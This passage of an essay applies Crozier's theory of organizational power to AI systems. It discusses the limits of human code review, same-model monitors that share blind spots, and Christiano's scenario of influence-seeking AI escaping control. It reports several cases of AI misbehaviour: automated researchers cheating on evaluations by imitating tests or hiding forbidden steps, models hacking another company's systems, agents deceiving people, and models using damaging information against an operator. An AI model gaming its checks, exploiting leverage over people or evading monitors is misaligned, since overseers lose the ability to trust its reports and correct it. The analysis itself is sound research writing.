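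At A1 the crews still depended on the engineers, who could presumably have delayed a change as a maintenance worker could delay a repair. But Bourrier described a close and supportive relationship between the engineers and the foremen. The crews did not resent needing help, partly because their union did not want them to take on tasks outside their defined jobs. Having many engineers on site may also have made it hard for any one of them to cause delays, though Bourrier did not test this.

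She found more friction between maintenance and operations, the department that ran the reactor. Maintenance crews could not start work on equipment until a shift supervisor in operations had authorized it. Here the repairers had to wait, which shows that maintenance is not naturally the stronger side. A1 handled the conflict with a planning centre of almost 100 people. A2 had a planning service of only 37 and mostly left the two departments to negotiate directly.

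Bourrier acknowledged that her findings went against what her method leads researchers to expect, which is informal bargaining and rule-bending everywhere. But she did not measure how much leverage each group had, and she did not observe the plants before they adopted these arrangements. Strict safety regulation may also have made workers unusually careful to follow the rules. Her study is good evidence that skilled maintenance does not always produce the open struggle Crozier found, but it cannot show which arrangement prevented it.

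### Three weeks without the technician

Managers may also try to regain authority without really reducing their dependence on the experts. Colmellere observed such an attempt in April 2004 in a 54-person shop at a pharmaceutical plant with 650 employees. Management had increasingly outsourced repairs since 1990. The shop's two maintenance technicians spent much of their time planning and managing contracts, often far from the machines, but they still looked after the most complex equipment, including a specially built nozzle the workers called the "beast of grief".

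When the nozzle failed, the whole shop stopped. Two engineers responsible for production and processes formed a task force with the plant's head of maintenance to find the fault. They did not ask the technician who knew the nozzle best, although the deputy plant manager knew he had the necessary skill. They checked the nozzle part by part against its documents and called the manufacturer, which could not help because the plant had modified the nozzle so many times.

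After three weeks the task force called the technician. He examined the nozzle closely and saw that a small part his colleague had added was preventing it from working. The colleague had been trying to improve the equipment but had not recorded the change. The repair took a few hours.

Colmellere thinks the managers waited so long because they wanted to use the repair to restore their authority over the production teams, who had a reputation for being unmanageable. Asking for help would have made them look less competent. They also blamed the breakdown on one person's failure to follow procedure, which supported their case for stricter control. Afterwards the shop got another maintenance manager but no more technicians, and its contracts with outside repairers did not change. Conflicts and equipment problems continued.

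The technician seems to have had much less influence than Crozier's maintenance workers, even though he was very hard to replace. At daily meetings the technicians spoke only when asked. The technician recalled that managers had once wanted to install an unnecessary steam heater and had listened to his objections only after he brought in an outside specialist. The managers needed his knowledge but did not act as if they did, and the shop lost three weeks of production. An organization can apparently deprive an expert of influence without becoming any less dependent on him.

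The case does not show how often this happens. Colmellere could not interview the technician who had made the modification, and the managers may have delayed partly because they thought a systematic search would work. But the manufacturer's failure to find the fault shows a danger in relying on outsiders. A manager may think he can call an outsider instead of depending on his technician, then discover during a breakdown that the outsider knows the machine only as it left the factory.

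### Does new technology remove the uncertainty or move it?

The pharmaceutical shop was also replacing its computer system when the nozzle failed. European and American drug regulations required a record of each action during production. These records could reduce uncertainty about what operators did, and managers hoped they would help them control the production teams. But the three members of the task force did not know how to start tests on the new system or interpret its screens, and needed help from two computer specialists. Its readings could also mislead anyone who did not compare them with what was happening in the equipment.

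The technicians complained that the outside maintenance companies were gaining power. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and Colmellere did not study the contractors' work. Still, the complaint is consistent with management making its staff easier to replace by becoming more dependent on a few suppliers. Hiring contractors weakens the factory's own technicians only as long as management can also do without the contractors.

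The American organization researcher Stephen Barley studied a similar shift in hospitals in the 1980s, when CT scanners were new. Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, while technologists operate the equipment and usually rank below them. *Institution and Action*, an account of the study by the podcast Talking About Organizations, reports that the radiologists eventually had to defer to the technologists' knowledge because they did not understand the equipment themselves. The scanner reduced uncertainty about what was inside a patient's body, but it also created a new task that the radiologists did not fully understand.

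Barley found, however, that two similar radiology departments ended up with very different structures after they introduced the same kind of scanner, according to *Same technology, different outcome?* (2010), a re-analysis of his data. Who gains power therefore depends on what the machine does, who learns to use it, and whether other people are able and willing to learn from them.

The same problem could arise with the fault display in the factory example. The display reduced how much the repairer could cost the operator from €40 to €10, but only if it identified the right fault. If it starts showing the wrong fault and only its manufacturer can correct it, the operator and the repairer may both have to wait for the manufacturer.

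## Do AI systems now do work that overseers can neither inspect nor easily replace?

CT scanners gave radiologists a machine they did not fully understand, but people still operated it. Some AI systems now write software and run experiments with little human help. The overseers of such a system are the people or bodies responsible for checking and correcting its work. The system would be in a position like that of Crozier's maintenance workers if its overseers could not inspect its work properly, if other activities suffered when it stopped, and if it were difficult to replace. Whether a system would ever use such a position is a separate question.

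Most of the evidence comes from software development and the companies that build AI. The systems run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text and code by training on huge amounts of text. Much of the published evidence concerns Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic.

### What can an overseer inspect?

Suppose an AI system writes a program that calculates a factory's wages. An overseer can check the result by working out a few payslips herself. She can check the method by reading the program, which may reveal a mistake that didn't affect those payslips. Or she can examine the AI system to find out whether its next program is likely to be sound.

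Examining the system itself is hardest, because a model's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically, and nobody can yet tell from them what the model will do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, contrast this with nuclear power, where operators sit examinations on plants whose principles engineers understand well.

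Reading the program is easier, but the overseer may learn less from it than she expects. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to a complex program is not meaningful, because even the program's developers often don't understand what a change will affect. They recommend tests or formal proofs instead. They also distinguish mistakes a reviewer misses through carelessness, which a second review can catch, from mistakes she lacks the understanding to recognize, which more review will not catch. This applies to changes written by people too, but AI makes the problem worse, mainly by producing so many more changes.

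In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

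| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

By April 2026, the company had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had earlier, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If the shares in the table apply to these volumes, the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

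There was no obvious sharp drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

These figures are weak evidence that the company could safely reduce review. A merge rate depends on the reviewers' leniency as well as the code's quality, and people won't revert a change because of a fault they haven't noticed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss hidden defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. In Crozier's story, too, nobody seems to have noticed the badly maintained part until the equipment broke down.

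The figures also don't show that people were unable to inspect the code. AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer, so reviewers apparently still found things to comment on in the code they read. The company could have had more of the code read by hiring reviewers or accepting slower growth, so at least part of the problem was cost.

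Review also seems limited elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without explicit review. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found more code but fewer human review comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. His remark alone doesn't establish how common this is at OpenAI.

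### Work that people cannot reliably judge

Reviewers at the software company were short of time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes work that reviewers might be unable to check even with more time. The paper is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended.

They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few people could define exactly what makes it one. The difficulty lies with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their argument about these tasks goes roughly like this:

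1. Before a developer releases a new model, it needs to estimate how likely the model is to be secretly pursuing an aim of its own.
2. It cannot safely find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty.
3. Somebody must then judge how much each piece of evidence proves and how far the pieces depend on one another. People often judge such things badly.
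4. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss.
5. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here they may come to light only after the developer has released a dangerous model.

The third step matters because research can mislead even when every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all provide evidence that a model is safe but share an assumption nobody has noticed. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model has a hidden aim, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it has none. If the papers are independent, each doubles the odds against a hidden aim, so ten papers raise them to 1,024 to 1 and the probability of a hidden aim falls to about 0.1%. If the shared assumption means the ten papers provide only as much evidence as one, the odds are 2 to 1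 and the probability is still 33%.

A woman operating a cigarette machine could not tell whether a repair needed all morning, but she could see when the machine was running again. In the research Bowkis and colleagues describe, there may be no way to tell whether the work has succeeded until it is too late.

They argue their case without measuring how many mistakes reviewers miss. They accept that human research also contains undetected errors and that many errors in current AI work are fairly easy to catch, but they claim that AI errors will be harder to find. Training on human approval is a good reason to expect this. They also argue that reviewers may struggle to spot AI mistakes because those mistakes are unlike human ones, but this seems less convincing. In their example, an AI system doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for.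 A reviewer might notice that name precisely because it is so odd.

### When the outcome is enough

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful because he thinks people can judge much of this research. He distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI system. Outputs are easiest to judge when the aim is to improve a number. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics have a good record of settling its disputes. Conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the answer, has a much weaker record.

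Carlsmith groups much alignment research with ordinary science. He would automate that part first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, researchers might use an AI system's performance on tasks they can check to predict its performance on tasks they cannot. Bowkis and colleagues object that researchers cannot directly confirm such a prediction without some way to judge the harder tasks. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour can still be very informative as long as the system is not deliberately hiding something.

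Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* how far measured outcomes can guide AI work. They gave automated researchers, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. An automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. It then used the score to try again, for up to 48 hours.

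The evaluator ran three to five tests without revealing the questions. For each test, it calculated what share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these shares so that a lack of improvement on a single test made the total zero, even if the method had closed 90% of the gap on two others.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's performance on a test that the automated researchers had never worked on. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the machines, because the people had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after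 seeing a score. The best of about 150 automated attempts is also likely to have scored well partly by luck. But overseers could see that a method worked on an unseen test without following the reasoning behind it.

Scores alone were not enough to catch cheating, however, so the work also had to be read. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data to imitate the tests or concealed a forbidden step.

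People also had to choose the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults have no test yet and that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. Chen and colleagues chose the faults they studied partly because they were measurable, and contrasted them with the hard-to-judge tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles might suggest.

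### Can one AI system check another?

In Chen's experiment, the monitor that read the automated researchers' code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers. Such arrangements are spreading because people cannot keep up with the volume. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checked every action before an agent took it and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of these reached a human.

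A second check helps most when it catches the faults that the first one misses. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20 of every 100 faults. If a second reviewer also misses 20%, independently of the first, only 4 faults get past both. If it misses 60% of the faults that the first missed, 12 get through. If it misses all the same faults as the first, all 20 get through, and the second review only makes people more confident in the result.

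Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlap among models that share weights, training data or training methods. A monitor that runs on the same model as the system it watches shares all three. It may still catch some problems, because reviewing another system's code is a different task from writing its own and can expose flaws it would otherwise miss. Chen's monitor did catch cheating, but nobody knows how much it missed. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, since the model's attempts to misbehave still tended to appear in its written reasoning. The company warned that this might not be true of future models.

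Anthropic also has Claude automatically review every proposed change to its code. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote that faulty code. Claude may catch a smaller share of the bugs in code that Claude wrote, because the writer and reviewer are then more likely to share a misunderstanding.

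A model from another company would have different weights but might have learned from much of the same text. To find out how independent two checkers are, an organization could plant known faults and count how many both miss. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether the usual oversight catches it.

Crozier's foreman had a similar problem when he took his complaint to the technical engineer. The engineer knew the machines but needed the maintenance workers' support, so his opinion was hardly independent.

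### How much other work depends on these systems?

The published figures on centrality mostly measure how much work these systems affect, not how quickly that work would suffer without them. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

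In September the company published a broader measure, in which Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, "leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the next level down, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of "leads" does not require the person who approves the work to understand it.

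Anthropic compiled these figures about itself, and it sells the product they describe. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it based the index on internal records, including workplace chat messages on Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The rise from under 1% to 26% is so large that even considerable error would still leave an increase, but the exact share is less reliable.

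It is harder to say how quickly other work would suffer. Software that Claude has already written would keep running if Claude were unavailable for a day. Anthropic describes an emergency in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, and the company estimated that finding it would normally have taken two to three days. On that estimate, losing Claude would have caused a serious delay but not a permanent halt.

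Claude also does some work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have left most of those errors unfixed. Claude's share of the code therefore overstates how much of the company's essential work depends on it.

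Faster coding can make these systems more central because review then becomes the slowest step. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, and review takes 2 of those. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the constraint at Anthropic. Managers who want to go faster then have a strong reason to hand the review to AI as well, as the company in He's study largely did. If the AI systems then failed, review would stop along with the writing.

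### What could replace them?

The simplest replacement for an AI system is another one. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI, compared models using chess-style ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. By the usual chess formula, voters would prefer the highest-rated model's answer to the lowest's about 53% of the time. The best model with publicly available weights, which anyone can run without the developer's permission, was 3.3% behind the best closed model, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

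These ratings probably make replacement look easier than it is, because voters choose between answers and do not test whether a model can take over a research project. But the company in He's study did replace its main coding tool. It introduced Claude Code in July 2025 and retired Cursor the following February, while its output kept rising. However, it had seven months to switch, and the records do not include which model was running inside either tool.

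He and colleagues also found signs that switching tools could reduce developers' output. A developer's output was about 1.5 times its earlier level three months after starting to use AI, and twice its earlier level after nine months. If developers gained partly by learning how to work with a particular tool, a new one might set them back for a while, but they would lose little if they mostly learned how to work with AI in general. The study could not distinguish between these explanations or establish that AI use caused the gain, since productive developers also use AI more.

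Going back to people would cost more. Chen and colleagues estimate that an automated researcher costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. An hour of each does not produce the same work, but a manager who wanted people to take over would have to justify a much higher hourly cost. People could probably take over with less disruption in the older parts of the software at He's company, where AI adoption had no statistically clear effect on output.

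People may also become less able to take over. In a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues summarize, developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who worked with AI were not significantly faster on average, and they understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it. An overseer needs these abilities. But the experiment concerned people who were learning something new, so it did not test whether an engineer with twenty years' experience loses her skill after a year of leaving the code to AI, or how quickly she could recover it.

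Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to find out whether people still understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, as in an oral examination. If they could not, any release that depended on it would have to wait. If a proportion f of all such work would fail and the auditors chose n pieces at random, their chance of finding at least one failure would be

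1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance, but if f is 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. A person who can explain a program may still be unable to do the work herself, though one who can't explain it is unlikely to repair it quickly. Bodkin and colleagues would give a team two months to recover its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves.

A developer can also stop using or training a system without a replacement ready, if it is willing to accept the loss. The factory director in Crozier's story would not risk a strike, but OpenAI accepted some loss in the summer of 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The pause meant giving up time in a fast-moving industry.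 It was only a partial test of OpenAI's dependence, though, because halting the training of new models is easier than taking away the ones that engineers already use every day.

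## Who would hold the leverage: the AI system, its supplier or the staff who understand it?

An organization can depend on something that has no power over it. When OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, it gave up time but did not have to negotiate with the models. Similarly, an ice-cream seller loses her stock if her freezer fails on a hot day, but she has no reason to do the freezer favours, because it wants nothing and favours would not make it cool better.

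To have leverage, a party must want something and be able to vary its cooperation to get it. The seller's freezer can do neither, but her dependence on it may still give someone else leverage. If only one mechanic in town can repair it, he can charge her more in July than in January. If only the manufacturer sells the parts, it can charge them both more. Similarly, a company's dependence on an AI system might give leverage to the system, its supplier, or the employees who know how to get good work out of it.

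### What the maintenance workers had besides the repairs

Control of repairs mattered a great deal in the tobacco factories, but the maintenance workers also had other advantages:

- They had a shared interest in keeping outsiders away from their work.
- They knew how much other people needed them.
- They stayed for years, so a favour or an insult in spring could still count in autumn.
- They stood by one another, and the director expected them all to strike over the punishment of one man.
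- Their managers could hardly punish them, let alone dismiss them.

An AI system can share an interest with other systems only if it behaves as though it has an aim of its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent evidence that AI agents acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people or other agents. If a model did have such an aim, its copies might share it more fully than any repair crew could, because they all have the same weights. But each copy might instead aim only to complete its own task, in which case the copies would have separate aims.

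Awareness is probably easier for an AI system to acquire, since one that can read a company's email and code could work out who would suffer from a delay. It may not need this awareness, because a strategy in Crozier's sense does not have to be conscious. If training happened to reward code that only the same model could follow easily, the model would become harder to replace without planning to.

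Lasting membership is harder for an AI system to achieve. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reviews the economics of people who act on behalf of others, and points out that a worker can take the benefits of a strong position as higher pay or more free time. An AI agent might instead take extra computing power for its own purposes. But an agent that its owner switches off after each task cannot save anything for later or repay a favour. An agent that keeps notes or controls an account from one task to the next would have more to bargain with.

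AI systems can apparently act together. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had done so in the attack on Hugging Face, although their apparent motive was to understand how an evaluation would score them, not to bargain with anyone. Copies of a model might also all stop working at once because they share a fault. That could be as disruptive as a strike, but managers could not negotiate an end to it.

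AI systems have no legal protection from dismissal. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying slaves who earned something beyond subsistence, because AI systems will also have owners, at least at first. The comparison suggests that a party may gain from being useful even without a right to a wage or to refuse work. Such gains are insecure, though, because an owner may be able to take them back.

### The case that AI systems would gain leverage

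Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gives an influential argument that AI systems could acquire a great deal of power over the people who use them. It doesn't require a sudden takeover or a developer who wants this to happen. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI by searching through an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeping those that score well.
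2. Once the search includes systems that understand the world well, a system that seeks influence will also score well, because doing its job properly is a good way to get influence.
3. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence.
4. Such systems at first make themselves useful and look harmless. They earn money for their owners, for example, or give sensible advice so that more people consult them.
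5. People can stop them only if they know something the systems do not. If people use AI to watch the systems, the watchers are subject to the same pressure to seek influence.
6. Eventually society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems then have less reason to cooperate, and they stop.

The first five steps resemble the way an ambitious maintenance service might gain power. The sixth is different because the maintenance workers always needed the factory to keep running, whereas the systems Christiano describes cooperate only until they no longer need to. If he is right, AI systems might hold the kind of leverage Crozier described only briefly, and people might not notice, since the systems would avoid making open demands.

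He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it. The leaders panic and try to respond, but they depend on the same systems to do so. The director of the tobacco factory had a similar problem with his maintenance service.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, and Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He finds it very plausible that this would happen by default, partly because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence. But he also sees reason for hope, because training changes a model gradually and so might produce one that does roughly what people want before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

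In Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* tests, models used damaging information against an operator they worked for. This is closer to the maintenance workers' tactics than an ordinary mistake is, because such information is useful in a bargain only if the other side would give something up to keep it quiet. The tests show that models can do this, but not how often they would do it in ordinary work or whether the operator would give in.

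A comment on Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) summarizes *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), which tested agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple online shopping task. Both overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 responded with more nuance to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 followed its earlier training more rigidly.

Rigid behaviour of this kind gives a model very little leverage. A shopping agent that refuses to buy something, whoever asks and whatever they offer, has no more to bargain with than the pay clerk did. The refusal may deny the user what she wants, but the agent gains nothing by it. If anyone benefits, it is more likely to be the developer who trained the model to refuse.

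### What developers can do that a factory director could not

The best reason to doubt that AI systems will gain much leverage is that their developers have far more control over them than the tobacco monopoly had over its repairmen. A developer can retrain a model that behaves badly or go back to an older version. It can also test copies of the model in thousands of invented situations.

Carlier and Davidson note that an AI system is easy to copy, whereas a person can pass on her skills only by teaching them. This difference may matter most in determining who holds the leverage. If the Monopoly could have copied a good repairman overnight, a woman whose machine had broken down would have had plenty of other people to ask. Carlier and Davidson expect competition between AI agents to limit how much any of them can extract.

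A copy of an AI system is a real alternative to it only if the copy behaves differently. Suppose a company's AI agent takes five hours over jobs that could be done in two. Running ten copies gets more work done, but if each copy also takes five hours, the company still doesn't know that the jobs could take two. It would learn more from a different model, or from a person who could do a few of the jobs herself.

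Retraining has a similar weakness, since a developer can correct only the problems it notices. If the developer rewards the model for passing an honesty test, the model may become honest or may only learn to pass the test.

These powers also belong mainly to the developer. A hospital that uses a model over the internet usually can't retrain it or go back to a version the developer has withdrawn. The hospital can only complain or change supplier.

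### Do cleverer agents keep more for themselves?

Economists call someone who acts for another person an agent, and the other person the principal. Hanson, an economist, answered Christiano using research on this relationship. An agent can earn an "agency rent", a gain beyond the normal cost of hiring her, when the principal and other possible agents cannot see everything she knows and does. The principal may also suffer what Hanson calls "agency failure", a loss that benefits nobody, for instance because the agent does the wrong work.

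He thought it plausible that both losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If *V* is the value of the work after normal costs and *s* the share lost to rents and failures, the principal keeps

*V*(1 − *s*)

Suppose an agent produces work worth €100 and the principal loses 15% of it, keeping €85. If a cleverer agent produces work worth €200 and the principal still loses 15%, he keeps €170. The cleverer agent would leave him worse off only if the share he loses rose above 57.5%, because 42.5% of €200 is €85. Hanson read Christiano as predicting something even more extreme, that better AI would make people drastically worse off, and knew of nothing in the research to support it.

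Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers. He suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones. Economic models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the rents those agents gain are typically modest. According to Hanson, agents are harder to manage when they can hide more of what they do, when results are a poor guide to their effort, when they are more unusual, and when they can coordinate more easily. Copying an AI agent makes it less unusual, which should make it easier to manage, but may also help the copies coordinate, which would make them harder to manage.

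In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), Stuart Armstrong objected that Hanson had assumed too much protection for the principal. Armstrong wrote that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop them. The young monarch may be safe with brilliant ministers as long as there are courts, an honest treasurer and other ministers who want to replace them, but the brilliant ministers become more dangerous if they also control the courts.

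Carlier and Davidson thought people could probably enforce agreements while AI systems were about as capable as humans, or if other powerful systems helped. They added that people who could not enforce agreements would quickly realise this and stop using AI. One commenter thought this debatable, with good reason. A company might not discover the problem until it already depended on the system, or it might keep using the system for fear of losing business to competitors.

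Christiano, when asked, said his scenario did not require enormous rents. AI agents might earn ordinary rents at first, and the serious loss would come later, when they had accumulated more influence over the future than people had. Suppose people own 100 units of wealth, which grows by 2% a year, and AI systems own 1 unit, which grows by 10%. After 61 years the systems would own about as much as people. People would by then be more than three times as rich as at the start, so this could happen without any single year looking like a disaster.

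On this reading, Hanson could be right about individual transactions and Christiano about the long run. But Christiano's long-run argument works only if AI systems can keep what they gain and use it for their own purposes. If their owner takes all the proceeds, they have nothing to invest.

Carlier and Davidson concluded that the economic research could not settle the matter. They searched extensively and consulted specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal was less able to reason than the agent. The conclusions of such models also depend heavily on their assumptions, so a result about managers and salesmen may not apply to anything else. Hanson replied that he had never claimed the research was strong evidence against Christiano. He had only said that people who think AI is radically different from the usual cases should have to argue for that view.

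Carlier and Davidson had originally written that agents *will* get some rents when their interests differ from the principal's and he can't fully monitor them. In another comment, the AI researcher Wei Dai pointed out that competition might remove these rents, and that in one standard model the agent gets none because the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Carlier and Davidson then changed "will" to "could". The point about competition fits what Emerson wrote about alternatives.

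### Can the supplier bargain with its model?

A supplier wants revenue and may also want a say in how customers use its models. It can raise the price, change the model or stop supplying it, possibly for many customers at once.

The more notice a supplier must give before cutting off an AI model, the less leverage it gets from being able to do so. Suppose a firm would lose €5,000 for every day without its model and needs 120 days to switch to another. If the supplier can cut it off overnight, the firm stands to lose €600,000. If the supplier must give 76 days' notice, the firm is without a model for 44 days and stands to lose €220,000.

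OpenAI gave Cursor, a tool that lets programmers use AI models from several companies, 76 days' notice that it would stop supplying it with models. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent two weeks earlier. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published in August 2026, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI would withdraw its models on 12 November and provide no future ones.

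Cursor did not seem to depend much on OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that, according to Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic. Truell had an interest in playing down the loss, but users could still reach these models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

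On the day of the deadline, OpenAI extended Cursor's access. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, described in Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The tool, by then called Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the newest ones, and the agreement would strengthen protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their output. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

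OpenAI may have used the threat of withdrawal to get those protections. It may also have backed down because it wanted the business. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI might have wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX might have wanted to keep a popular supplier in a product that had cost it $60 billion. If both guesses are right, each company depended on the other, and OpenAI had less of an advantage than its power to cut Cursor off might suggest.

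### When the customer is a government

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a much more powerful customer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the department's dispute with Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

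In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that his department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from the department's business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The court later pointed out that he had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

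Anthropic refused, and Hegseth made the declaration. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Yet the department required the company to provide Claude for up to six months, according to evidence summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department could replace Claude eventually, but apparently not immediately.

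Neither side had enough power, in Emerson's sense, to overcome the other's resistance. Anthropic could not make the department accept two contractual limits, and the department could not make Anthropic drop them, even though the company said it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The department had a much greater ability to punish than the factory director, but punishing Anthropic did not get it the agreement it wanted.

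The courts disagreed about whether the declaration was lawful. In August the California court ruled mainly for Anthropic and found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic could get into the model after deployment. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

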